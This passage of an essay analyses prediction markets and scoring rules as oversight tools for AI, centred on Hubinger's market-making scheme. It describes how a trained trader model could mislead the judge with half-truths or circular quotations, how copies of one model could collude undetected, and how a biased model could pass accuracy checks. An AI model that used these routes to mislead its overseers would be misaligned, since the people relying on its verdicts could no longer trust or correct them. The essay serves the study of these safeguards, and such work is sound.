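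The size of the distortion depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. Suppose the only honest forecast is 0.6, and raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the true probability by 4 points. Under the quadratic rule, the best-scoring forecast is 0.8, which raises the true probability to 0.68. Choosing it reduces the predictor's expected loss only from 0.240 to 0.232, but makes the forecast wrong by 12 percentage points.

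The error can't exceed the strength of the reaction (0.4 here) times the distance between the forecast and 0.5. In this example, the limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the predictor's error. Under the logarithmic rule, the error is at most about 0.22 times the strength of the reaction, or 0.09 for a reaction of 0.4.

For yes-or-no questions, operators can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, but the rule must then reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This limit is a problem for the version of Hubinger's scheme in which the predictor forecasts written answers.

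Dividing influence among many traders works better. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a market whose forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts, with each trader scored separately. The limit on a trader's error is then proportional to its weight. In the example above, a lone trader reports 0.8 when the true probability is 0.68. With two equal traders, each reports 0.65 when the true probability is 0.62, and with ten, each reports 0.607 when it is 0.603. Hubinger's scheme, however, gives all the weight to a single predictor. And even a large crowd of honest traders could settle on 0.9 in the bank example, because that forecast would come true.

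Training can also steer a predictor towards an honest forecast if each update treats the latest outcome as a fixed fact and moves the prediction towards it. Which honest forecast it reaches depends on where it started. This approach is close to what Hubinger wants from a single-step predictor. However, *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a model might still learn to influence outcomes, for example if it searches for the prediction with the highest expected score or if developers repeatedly keep whichever models scored best.

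### Making predictors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* offers a remedy and illustrates the problem with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for this group can be accurate, because a forecast of 90% gets them the care and lowers their risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% denies them the care and leaves their risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which also denies them the care.

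The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts of a patient's chance of dying, one with extra care and one without. An honest predictor forecasts 20% with the care and 90% without it. The hospital then provides the care, and the predictor's expected loss under the quadratic rule is 0.16. But if the predictor falsely forecasts a 95% chance of death with the care, the hospital withholds it. The predictor is then scored only on its honest forecast of 90%, and its expected loss falls to 0.09.

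The remedy is to ask two predictors and pay each one the other's loss minus its own. For each option, the hospital uses the more hopeful forecast. If both predictors falsely forecast 95%, each receives zero. If one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital uses that forecast and the patients get the care. The honest predictor's expected loss is 0.16 and the liar's is 0.7225, so the honest predictor gains 0.5625 on average. Neither predictor benefits from making the outcome easier to forecast, because that helps its rival just as much.

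*Joint Scoring Rules* proves that in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the decision maker takes the best option and the predictors are honest about it. If the scoring rule has to treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only this kind of competition can achieve that.

In a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, models trained in the ordinary way learned to influence the decision. They became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but less accurate across all eight. Models that competed with copies of themselves stayed accurate about all the actions and led to better decisions. Competition also removed much of the tendency to influence decisions from models that had already learned it.

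The proof assumes that all the predictors have access to the same true probabilities, which is a serious limitation when one of them is better informed. If an uninformed rival always predicts 0.5, its expected loss is 0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting the informed predictor's loss from the rival's therefore leaves the informed predictor with the same incentive to favor a predictable outcome. Two copies of one model are more likely to satisfy the assumption because they have the same information.

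Competition also doesn't change the trader's incentives. If the trader is about to mislead the judge into a verdict of 0.90, two honest predictors will both forecast 0.90.

### Misleading the judge with a true fact

The trader can mislead the judge without lying. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example of a half-truth, one true fact moves the judge's estimate from 0.1 to 0.4, and adding its context lowers the estimate to 0.2.

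The table shows how much the judge's forecast improves under the logarithmic rule. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the gains when the event happens as log 4 and log 2. The last two columns average the gains over both outcomes, one using the probability the judge ends up believing and the other using 0.2, the probability that both facts support.

| What the judge hears | Judge's estimate | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't | Average gain, by the judge's estimate | Average gain, by the informed estimate |
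|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fact only | 0.4 | 1.386 | −0.405 | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| Both facts | 0.2 | 0.693 | −0.118 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

A market that settled on the event would, on average, pay according to the last column, so a trader who stopped at 0.4 would lose money. A market that settles on the judge's opinion pays according to the second-to-last column, so a trader who leaves out the context earns 0.311 instead of 0.044, about seven times as much.

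In the example, the judge's estimate of 0.4 is reasonable based on the first fact alone. The context then has a two-thirds chance of raising the probability to 0.5 and a one-third chance of lowering it to 0.2, which averages to 0.4. The judge's mistake is to forget that the trader chose what to reveal.

A judge who knew that the trader had the context could take its silence as a sign that the context points to 0.2, since revealing a context that pointed to 0.5 would have increased the trader's payment to 0.511. The judge should then settle on 0.2. But this reasoning requires the judge to know what the trader knows. An engineer who hasn't read the program can't tell whether the trader stopped because it was hiding something or because it had nothing more to say.

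### Whether a later argument can undo the damage

Hubinger answers a similar worry in the comments on *AI safety via market making*. A commenter imagined a trader that has to report the sum of 100 numbers. The trader says it picked two at random, got 20 and 30, and so estimates the sum at 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest numbers, and the true sum is about 1,000.

Hubinger replied that this trick earns nothing in the long run if another argument can change the judge's mind back, because the predictor will learn to expect the correction. By the same reasoning, a predictor that expected the trader to reveal the context of the half-truth would output 0.2 from the start.

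The commenter objected that exposing the false sample may require a long list of additions, and the whole exchange has to fit in the transcript. Hubinger suggested a shortcut, in which the trader reports that, according to the predictor, the judge should not be convinced by the argument. But the judge would then be relying on the predictor, which has learned only to forecast the judge's opinions.

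False answers can also support each other. In another of the commenter's examples, the trader defends the claim that 8 − 5 = 2 by quoting the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, then defends that answer by quoting the predictor's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger thinks a judge could, at least in theory, insist that every claim rest on simpler ones until the judge reaches something they can check. The commenter doubted that people could do this in practice, because outside simple calculations it often isn't clear what the simpler case is.

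Even a short correction may never happen if the run is about to end. As with the single hidden coin, a trader in the last round would reveal the context only half the time, so even a predictor that knew the context would predict 0.3 instead of 0.2.

Hubinger's reply also depends on the trader being single-step. In an LMSR settled on the judge's opinion, a trader that had already moved the price to 0.4 could earn 0.092 on a new trade by revealing the context and moving the price to 0.2. A single-step trader would do this, but a trader that counted its total profit would withhold the context, because the correction would reduce that total from 0.311 to 0.044.

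Finally, a false rebuttal can change the judge's mind back after a correct argument. If the judge still believes the false rebuttal after hearing every reply to it, the predictor will learn to forecast the wrong verdict from the first round.

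## The case that better rules can protect the verdict

A trader profits from misleading the judge only if the judge's opinion decides the payments and nobody corrects that opinion in time. Both conditions depend on the scheme's rules, so a designer could accept every example so far and conclude only that the rules need to change.

### Settling the market on a later report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do without a judge. Traders arrive one at a time and each states a probability once. After every report there is a small, fixed chance that the market ends, and the last report then takes the place of the outcome. If that report is r, a trader who moved the price from p_old to p_new receives

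r × log(p_new / p_old) + (1 − r) × log((1 − p_new) / (1 − p_old)).

Each trader except the last k receives what a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with b = 1 would pay on average if the probability of yes were r, the last report. For example, a trader who raised the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.331 if the last report is 0.9 and loses 0.639 if it is 0.2. The last k traders receive a flat fee, whatever they reported.

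The last trader has seen all the earlier reports and has evidence of their own, so their report is a reasonable substitute for the truth. But earlier traders can influence that report by lying. Suppose the customers of the factory that may have used poor materials report in turn, and nobody will find out what the factory did. The price starts at 0.5. A first customer whose purchase survived should report 0.476, and expects to earn about 0.001. If they pretend it broke, they report 0.909, and later customers start from that figure.

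| Later customers | Average final report after the lie | Liar's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.389 |
| 10 | 0.863 | 0.282 |
| 20 | 0.791 | 0.117 |
| 30 | 0.714 | −0.062 |

The later customers believe the lie, but they also report their own experience, which gradually outweighs it. With 27 or more later customers, the first customer does better by telling the truth.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if k is large enough, honest reporting is an equilibrium. The required k depends mostly on how much each trader's evidence reveals. Their formula has to hold at any price the market might reach, so it is more cautious than the table. It gives 466 later reports for the factory and six for witnesses who are each right 80% of the time.

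The proof assumes that the traders' evidence is independent given the outcome, which rules out most complements. It also requires later traders to have evidence that earlier ones lack. If one AI model has read a whole program and the later traders have read only that model's report, they have no evidence to outweigh a lie, as in the first row of the table.

### Why the ending is random

If the traders knew when the market would end, the last k would know they were getting the flat fee. They would have no reason to be accurate, yet their reports would determine what everyone else earned. Because the ending is random, every trader has to consider that they might be scored.

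Srinivasan and colleagues suggest ending the market after each report with probability 1/(T + k), where T is the number of traders the operator wants to score on average. If T is 100 and k is 27, that probability is 1 in 127, and each trader has an 81% chance of being scored. An operator who trusts k people could put them last instead.

The random ending also makes collusion harder, because nobody can arrange for an accomplice to report last. Suppose honest traders would end the market at 0.2, ignoring the colluders' reports. One colluder raises the price from 0.5 to 0.8, hoping that another will end the market at 0.99. The first colluder would earn 0.456 if that happened and lose 0.639 if an honest trader reported last. The plan is profitable on average only if the colluders have more than a 58% chance of making the last report. A small group of strangers would fall short of that, but if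 an operator filled the market with copies of one AI model that shared a preference, the copies would make every report, including the last.

### Prices that rest on nothing

Traders in a market without an outcome can also agree on a meaningless number. If every trader expects the others to report 0.7 regardless of what they know, each does best by reporting 0.7 too. Under this rule, repeating the previous price earns nothing, so only the first trader would profit from such an agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues think this removes its appeal.

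However, if all the traders swapped yes and no, they would earn exactly as much as honest traders. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely, which seems right for people who have never met. It is less clearly unlikely for copies of a model trained together, which might settle on the same swap by accident, and no one could detect it from the payments.

A variant that pays traders sooner is much easier to exploit. It scores each trader against the report k places later. If k is even and the traders alternate between 0.01 and 0.99, each one reverses the previous report and matches the report they are scored against. Every trader then earns 4.503, for as long as the market runs. Scoring everyone against the same final report prevents this, because the intermediate prices cancel out as they do in an LMSR.

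In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) argue for settling a market on evidence that outsiders can inspect rather than on beliefs about beliefs.

There is also little evidence about how people respond to payments of this kind. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways of paying for reports that nobody can check. Most come with some proof that they reward honesty, but the experimental support is sparse and generally weak, partly because participants can't follow how their answers affect their pay.

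A simple mechanism related to the self-resolving market did better. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and told some of them that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a proven team. Those people were more accurate than participants without that incentive. Lehmann notes that they may have treated the team's forecasts as the truth, which is harder to do when the other forecasters know no more than you.

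Lehmann recommends scoring people against the truth when it is available, which only has to be some of the time. Experts asked whether ten scientific studies would hold up have reason to answer honestly about all ten if researchers might repeat any one of them. Similarly, an operator who could thoroughly audit a few randomly chosen programs could score reports against those audits instead of using the last report as a stand-in for the truth.

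### Scoring arguments after the last one

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh keep the judge but have copies of one model take turns arguing. They score each message only after the final message. Each copy acts only once, so the scheme doesn't need a trader that ignores its own future rewards.

The equilibrium comes from working backwards. Before sending a message, a copy must consider whether a later copy could profit by adding to it, and whether that addition would survive further additions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a message "inextensible" if every profitable reply to it can be followed by another profitable reply that makes the whole exchange inextensible. The second copy then stays silent because it expects to be answered. A half-truth fails this test if the missing context is easy to supply and nothing can refute that context.

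Leaving the number of copies open is meant to deter collusion, because another copy can always join and profit by exposing a group that misleads the judge together. In practice the operator has to stop adding copies at some point, and a copy that knew it was the last could mislead the judge unopposed.

The proof also assumes that the judge draws the correct conclusion from each message and starts with the same beliefs as the copies. A judge who still believed a fallacy after the last message would score the arguments based on that fallacy.

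### When the truth costs too much to defend

Even with an ideal judge, the scheme can suppress a correct argument that is too expensive to defend. This could happen with the password question. Suppose the program leaks passwords, the engineer will release it unless persuaded otherwise, and the right decision is worth 1 more than the wrong one.

Two of the messages are cheap. The first identifies the function that leaks passwords, and the second is a reply that the version on sale never runs that function. A third message, which costs 100, traces the calls through thousands of lines and shows that the function does run.

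If the first copy speaks, the second can earn almost 1 by refuting it, because no later copy would spend 100 to gain 1. The judge would end up believing the refutation and give the first message a reward of about −1. The first copy foresees this and says nothing, so the engineer releases the program.

The result reverses if the right decision is worth 1,000 more than the wrong one. A copy would then earn 900 by sending the third message, so it would do so if anyone denied that the function runs. Anyone who denied it would lose about 1,000, so nobody does, and the first copy can safely point out the leak. Nobody has to pay the 100, because a copy's willingness to pay it is enough to deter the denial.

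In this example, the scheme protects the judge only from mistakes that cost more than 100. The bound that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove would extend this pattern to other cases but offer little protection where the truth is expensive to defend, as it often will be in a long program.

The operator can't solve the problem by making every message free, because a copy's best message would then be everything it knows, which is more than the judge could read.

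### Paying for evidence as well as forecasts

In an ordinary market, a trader can profit from evidence without showing it to anyone. Hossain and colleagues pay traders to hand it over. They use an LMSR in which b falls as the market collects better evidence, and a trader receives

b_new × log(p_new) − b_old × log(p_old),

where both probabilities are the ones given to the answer that turns out to be right.

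Suppose the price is 0.5 and a trader submits evidence that lowers b from 1 to 0.9. If the trader leaves the price alone, they earn 0.069 whichever answer is right. If they believe the probability is 0.8 and also move the price there, they expect to earn 0.243, of which 0.193 is the usual reward for the forecast and 0.050 is for the evidence. The reward for evidence is larger when the market is less certain. With two possible answers, the operator can lose at most 0.693 times the starting value of b.

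However, the falling b makes the market cheaper to manipulate, because the cost of a lie is proportional to b. Once the evidence has halved b, moving the price from 0.8 to 0.95 costs a liar 0.070 instead of 0.140.

Hossain and colleagues prove that when a real event settles the market, a trader does best by submitting all of its evidence and reporting its true belief. The proof requires that adding evidence never lowers the quality score that determines b, but the score they suggest for these markets can break that requirement. It measures how far a submission moves the forecast of a language model acting as judge. In the half-truth example, the first fact alone would score higher than both facts together if the judge took it at face value. A trader that could submit only once would therefore earn more for its evidence by leaving out the second fact.

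### Letting the evidence settle the market

If no event will settle the question, the market can settle it from the evidence. Hossain and colleagues consider questions such as which of several language models is best at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and each model gets the question right or wrong. Once the market has collected K pieces, it picks its final answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports.

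A number called the temperature, τ, sets how strongly the odds favour the leader. On a yes-or-no question where each piece supports one answer,

chance of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)),

where d is the share of the evidence for yes minus the share for no.

Traders can now affect the result by withholding evidence. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. For a yes-or-no question, the limit is the trader's share of the K pieces of evidence divided by 2τ. The table applies this limit to a market that collects 100 pieces, 70 of them for yes, when one trader holds 20.

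| Temperature | Chance of settling on yes | Most that the trader can change it by withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | No useful limit |
| 1 | 60% | 10 percentage points |
| 10 | 51% | 1 percentage point |

A high temperature protects the market by making the result close to a coin toss. The more evidence one trader holds, the higher the temperature must be, so this protection makes the result most random when one trader is much better informed than the rest.

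Hossain and colleagues reply that the operator can use the lottery only to set payments and base its decision on the 70–30 split. That works for traders who care only about their payments. But a trader with an outside stake in the decision would care about the split, and a high temperature would not stop that trader from holding back its 20 pieces.

This arrangement suits test questions because each one has a fixed meaning. But a tally of separate pieces cannot represent evidence whose meaning depends on other evidence. The fact that a function runs only in test versions, for example, counts in the program's favour until somebody shows that the version on sale is a test version, and then it counts against the program.

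Traders might also invent evidence. Hossain and colleagues propose that a language model decide whether to admit each piece. Anyone who disagrees can stake money on a challenge and write a counter-argument, but they lose the stake if the model stands by its decision. Hossain and colleagues concede that the model remains a single point of failure. A trader who can mislead it can still influence the verdict, though a challenger who knows the decision is wrong has a reason to dispute it.

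The operator also has to recognise when evidence is new. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated markets on the release of datasets, in which a monitor gathered evidence for settling the contracts. When the operator rewarded the monitor for every report instead of for new evidence, the monitor filled the record with repeats. The average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world of up to 60 contracts. They recommend counting agreement among copies of one agent as a single source.

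### Letting arguments quote the predictor

Hubinger keeps the trader's reward the same but lets the trader's arguments quote the predictor's answers to other questions. This was his solution to the problem of adding up a long list.

The judge accepts only two kinds of argument. The first is that the sum of a one-number list is that number. In the second, the trader quotes the predictor's sums for the two halves of a list, and the judge adds them. For the list 7, 5, 9, 4, the trader quotes 12 for the first half and 13 for the second, so the judge gets 25.

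Hubinger then argues by induction. If the predictor gave a wrong answer for a one-number list, the trader could profit by pointing to the number, so training should remove the error. Now suppose the predictor is right about every list shorter than some length. If it were wrong about a list of that length, the trader could profit by quoting the correct answers for its two halves. If it is right, neither argument can change its answer. The predictor should therefore end up right about lists of every length. Even for a list of 1,024 numbers, the transcript needs only one addition.

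Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the proposal, warned that a wrong quotation could corrupt the training. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives 14 for the sum of 9 and 4. The trader quotes 12 and 14, the judge concludes that the total is 26, and training penalises the predictor if it gave 25.

This error should eventually disappear, because the judge can do the addition in a run about 9 and 4 alone. Another commenter expected accuracy to spread in this way from the simplest questions to harder ones. But small errors accumulate. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions, and if each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, all of them are right only 36% of the time.

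### Answers that support each other in a circle

Shah's larger objection is about circular support, as in his example with 8 − 5 and 2 + 5. The induction can't rule out such support when a question has no equivalent of a shorter list.

A program with two functions that call each other could produce the same problem. The trader defends the first function by quoting the prediction that the second is safe, and defends the second by quoting the prediction that the first is safe. If the judge accepts both arguments, the verdicts match the predictions and training has nothing to correct in the predictor. Hubinger suggested sometimes running the training procedure on the quoted question as well. That would catch an isolated mistake, but here the trader would use the second run to quote the prediction about the first function.

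In a debate, the opponent could show the judge the whole circle if it fits in the transcript, but Hubinger's judge may see only one quotation at a time. Shah wanted to see experiments, and allowed that the problem might be unimportant because a true claim usually has many possible lines of support, which are unlikely to all fail in the same way.

### Questioning the trader

Hubinger also adds cross-examination, which he borrowed from work on debate. Each argument comes with a copy of the trader, frozen when it wrote the argument. In the next round, the trader can question that copy and examine its internal workings with whatever tools exist.

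Suppose the trader claims to have checked every function in the program and found no leak, and this claim lowers the prediction from 0.60 to 0.20. In the next round, the trader asks the frozen copy what particular functions do, and the copy's answers show that it never read some of them. The judge disregards the claim, the prediction returns to 0.60, and the trader earns 0.40 for exposing its own lie. Once the predictor learns to expect this, it keeps its prediction at 0.60 and the trader earns nothing from the lie.

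Questioning might also uncover half-truths, since the trader could ask the frozen copy whether it knows anything that would change the judge's mind. This would bring out information that no other participant has, which later traders in a self-resolving market can't supply. But training doesn't reward the copy for answering truthfully, so the method depends on catching it in a contradiction or reading the answer from its internal workings. Hubinger claims only that cross-examination would discourage lies that get caught, and hopes that all lies will be caught.

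The same model also acts as both questioner and witness. If training has biased it towards calling programs safe, it may avoid asking the question that would expose a false claim of safety. An operator could have a different model ask the questions, but that model would need enough information about the program to recognise a false answer.

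## What laboratory markets with paid manipulators have shown

The theories so far mostly describe traders who reason correctly. Real people may fall for a bluff that a perfect reasoner would recognize, or distrust a correct price. Experimenters can measure both mistakes in a laboratory market, where they decide what each participant knows, pay some participants to distort the price, and compare the result with the right answer.

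### Paying half the traders for a high price

An experiment that Hanson, Oprea and Porter published in 2006 supports Hanson's optimism. People traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them learned one amount it would not pay, and the rest learned the other, so they could identify the correct amount only by combining their information. In some markets, half the traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. Everyone knew that some traders had this bonus, but not which ones.

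The traders with the bonus bid more, as expected. The other traders offset this by accepting lower prices, and the market was as accurate as before. They could do this because they knew which way the manipulators were trying to move the price. In Hanson and Oprea's model, too, a bias that everyone expects has no effect on the price.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) point out in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that the bonus was also a weak incentive. Any manipulator who raised the median price raised it for all the manipulators, so each would rather let the others pay to do it.

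The market also may not have been very accurate without a manipulator. Its design came from a 1988 study by Plott and Sunder, who reported that traders in such markets work out the asset's value. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that an attempt to repeat that result with an adequate sample largely failed. In *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (2008), Veiga and Vorsatz ran a similar market without a manipulator. When the asset was worth 125, their twelve traders together had enough information to work that out, but the average closing price was 311.

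### People who forecast from the price

An operator cares more about what people conclude from the price than about the price itself. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) added observers who couldn't trade and whose only information came from watching the market. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a private signal that was right two times in three. Observers earned a fixed sum for guessing the value correctly.

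Some traders had a target of 0 or 100 and earned a bonus for each percentage point of observers who guessed it. They also kept their trading profits and losses. These traders tried to move the price, but Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' guesses got worse. The observers guessed better than chance with or without manipulators, although the price reflected only part of what the traders knew.

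A yes-or-no guess doesn't measure confidence, though, so an observer whose confidence in the right answer fell from 99% to 51% would have made the same guess.

### A manipulator who knows the answer

Deck and colleagues kept most of this design but changed it to favour the manipulator. Eight traders with 300 points each traded shares worth 0 or 100, again with signals that were right two times in three. Forecasters watched and showed how sure they were by dividing 100 points between the two answers. Together, the eight signals pointed to the right answer in 17 of the 20 trading periods.

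In one treatment, a manipulator was active in 16 of those periods. The manipulator knew the true value and had 1,200 points, a third of all the money in the market. Trading losses didn't reduce the manipulator's pay, which depended only on the forecasters' mistakes. It was $6.25 for a period in which the forecasters put half their points on the wrong answer and $12.50 if they put all of them there. The traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be active but not when.

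The table shows how closely prices and forecasts followed the probability implied by all eight signals together. A correlation of 1 would mean they moved exactly in step with that probability, and 0 would mean they were unrelated to it.

| Treatment | Average price | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulator, 50% more cash | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulator in most periods | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.08 |

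The middle row shows that extra cash alone doesn't explain the collapse. The range in the last row covers three groups of ten forecasters. People who had practised as forecasters or traders did no better than chance. Novices did worse, because they tended to put more on the wrong answer.

The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, while the ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average. Hanson expects manipulators to lose money to informed traders, but here the manipulator was the best-informed trader.

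These results come from one session per treatment, and the same eight people traded in all 20 periods of the manipulated market, so a different group might have coped better. The manipulators were also experienced traders trading against beginners.

The balance between unfilled bids and unfilled offers still gave a clue to the true value, though the price did not. This was because the manipulators placed only 22% of the bids and offers, even though they took part in 57% of trades. The five forecasters who earned the most used this balance and ignored the price, while the five who earned the least followed the price. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, likewise found that people made worse forecasts from a summary of prices than from the full stream of bids, offers and trades.

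That remedy is not available in an LMSR, where the operator takes the other side of every trade, so no unfilled bids build up. It also would not help someone who sees only the probability that a trained predictor returns.

### A program that imitates an insider

A manipulator without inside information can still move prices if other traders believe that someone in the market has it. In *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market* (2009), Veiga and Vorsatz let twelve people, three of whom knew whether an asset's value was high or low, trade that asset. A simple computer program then joined the market, bought ten shares early in each period and sold them later, whatever the price. When the asset's value was low, the program's purchases raised even the last price of the period. Some of the uninformed traders apparently mistook the early purchases for an insider's and drove the price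 up further.

The 2008 paper reports the follow-up (the first study took longer to reach a journal). It covers 36 sessions with 432 students trading an asset worth 125, 375 or 525. The program was the same sort of uninformed robot throughout, but the students' own information varied. They knew that the robot was in the market but not how it traded. The table gives average prices when the asset was worth 125.

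| What the twelve students knew | Without the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Six could rule out one value, six knew nothing | 353 | 360 |
| All twelve could rule out one value | 334 | 350 |
| Four knew the exact value, eight knew nothing | 234 | 303 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Traders could infer little from a burst of buying when nobody had exact information, but when four people knew the value, the same burst looked like the work of one of them. A market with a well-informed trader was more accurate, but it was also the one that a manipulator could mislead by pretending to be informed.

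The effect faded before trading closed. The average last price was 237 with the robot and 213 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first study the effect lasted to the end, but each student started with two shares instead of four, so the robot's ten purchases equaled 42% of the students' shares instead of 21%. The first study also had three informed traders instead of four. Veiga and Vorsatz think both differences matter.

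The robot lost money on average in the first study but made money in the second. There, it earned 1,391 points a round when four students knew the exact value and more in the other two cases, compared with the average of 1,367 that anyone would have earned by not trading. The uninformed students earned about 1,230.

### Strategic trading without an outside stake

In the experiments so far, the manipulators either had a bonus or were machines that would trade in any case. Jian and Sami tested whether people withhold information or bluff when all they can gain is market profit. They ran several markets under market scoring rules, varying whether the order of trading was fixed and whether the traders' pieces of information were substitutes or complements. Complements give traders a reason to hold back.

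Chen and colleagues report that people behaved as the theory predicts when the order of trading was fixed, as it is in Hubinger's scheme. They suggest that manipulation does the most harm when participants know a lot about one another and reason about each other's moves.

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested the decision-market trick of lying about one option to get the other chosen. Participants recruited online traded on two urns of 100 balls, each containing either 32 or 68 black balls. They knew how many black balls each urn held, but the decision maker, who wanted to draw a black ball, did not. Each urn had its own LMSR market. When trading ended, the decision maker drew from the urn with the higher price and cancelled the bets on the other.

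Suppose urn A holds 68 black balls and is priced at 0.68, while urn B holds 32 and is priced at 0.60. If a trader only lowers B's price to 0.32, the ball is still drawn from A, so the bets on B are void and the trader earns nothing. The trader can move the draw to B by also lowering A's price to 0.30, and then expects to earn 0.160 when b = 1. The person drawing the ball then has a 32% chance of a black one instead of 68%.

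The trick is risky if a second trader who knows the numbers can move last. That trader can expect to earn 0.306 by moving A back to 0.68, and the first trader loses the same amount.

The experimental results were much as this example suggests. A trader who was alone with the market maker sometimes manipulated the decision, but only when the decision followed the prices closely, and even then the harm was small. When a second fully informed trader was present, Teschner and colleagues found no manipulation.

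The experimenters also tested the remedy of choosing an urn at random, with better odds for the one with the higher price. This led to more wrong decisions than following the prices, because the random choice sometimes picked the worse urn and there was little manipulation to counter.

People may have manipulated so little because they had only eight rounds to discover how to do it and their pay averaged about $2.50. A model rewarded over many thousands of runs during training has far more chances to discover it.

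### When suspicion does the damage

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied what decision makers do when they suspect manipulation. They first built a market that works well when no one manipulates it. Exactly one of three states was true, and each state had a contract that paid 10 points if that state was true. Four of the eight traders learned that one of the two false states was false, and the other four learned that the second was false.

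Four managers then saw all the trading prices and voted. Each state had a matching policy. A manager gained 400 points from the right policy, lost 400 from a wrong one, and gained 100 from keeping the status quo. A manager should therefore vote for a policy if its chance of being right is above 62.5%.

The experiment had 14 sessions of 14 periods each. In about half the periods, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 points (£10) if the managers adopted the policy for a state the manipulators knew to be false. In half the sessions, everyone learned at the start of each period whether manipulators were present. In the other half, everyone except the manipulators knew only that the chance of manipulators being present was 50%.

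| | None present, everyone knows | None present, others unsure | Present, everyone knows | Present, others unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state has the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes for the policy with the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Managers adopt the right policy | 93% | 76% | 59% | 43% |
| Managers adopt the manipulators' policy | 2% | 5% | 21% | 20% |

The second column shows the harm from suspicion alone. The prices were as informative as in the first column, but the managers used them less. They would have averaged 374 points if they had always voted for the policy with the highest price, but they actually averaged 237.

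Manipulators made the prices worse, but the highest price was still right more than 62.5% of the time, so following it would have beaten the status quo. The managers' own votes were worth less than 100 points on average, so they would have done better by ignoring the market. Caution can't explain this, because a cautious manager would have chosen the status quo. When everyone knew that manipulators were present, 30% of votes went to a policy that the prices pointed against.

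After every period, the managers learned which state had been true and whether manipulators had been active, but Choo and colleagues found no sign that the managers' voting improved with experience. The manipulators averaged at least 605 points, whereas they would have earned 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had adopted the right policy.

In the theory of outside stakes, Bob allows correctly for the chance that Alice is lying. These managers discounted the price too heavily, while the novices in Deck's experiment followed an uninformative one. Evidently, people can know that manipulation is possible without knowing how far to discount a price.

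People may trust arguments too much. Choo and colleagues cite experiments by Maciejovsky and Budescu, who compared markets with group discussions in which some participants had a reason to mislead the rest. The markets did better, but both participants and outside observers trusted the discussions more. A judge who reads a trader's arguments is more like someone in the discussions than someone in the markets.

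### Why the results differ

The experiments vary several things at once, so no single comparison isolates a cause.

| Experiment | What the manipulator knew | Size | What the manipulator gained from | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | As much as any other trader | Half the traders | High price, trading profit | None found |
| Oprea and colleagues | No more than the other traders | Some of the traders | Guesses that match a target, trading profit | None found |
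| Veiga and Vorsatz | Nothing | Bought 10 of 48 shares | Nothing (a program) | Temporary, in one case |
| Choo and colleagues | As much as half the traders | 2 of 8 traders | One wrong policy, trading profit | Worse prices and decisions |
| Deck and colleagues | The answer | A third of the cash | Forecasters' mistakes only | Useless prices |
| Teschner and colleagues, lone trader | Both urns' contents | The only trader | Trading profit | Small |

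The manipulator's aim seems to matter, as do knowledge and capital. In the two experiments that found no harm, the manipulators' target was unrelated to the truth. If both values were equally likely in the Oprea experiment, the target was the right answer about half the time, and in those cases the manipulators were pushing observers towards the truth. In the two experiments with the most harm, the manipulators gained only when someone made a mistake.

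A model with a fixed preference for calling programs safe would be of the first kind, and average accuracy is a poor way to catch it. The robot's purchases raised the price by 69 points when the asset was worth 125, but when it was worth 525, they moved the price slightly closer to that value. Similarly, if one program in 20 leaks passwords, a trader could persuade the judge that every program is safe, and the verdicts would still be right 95% of the time. To catch this, an operator would have to measure accuracy separately on programs known to leak.

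The experiments do not test a central part of Hanson's argument, that a manipulator's losses pay for research. The experimenters fixed the number of traders in each market and gave out information for free, so nobody could respond to a manipulator by learning more.

### One trader who knows more than the rest

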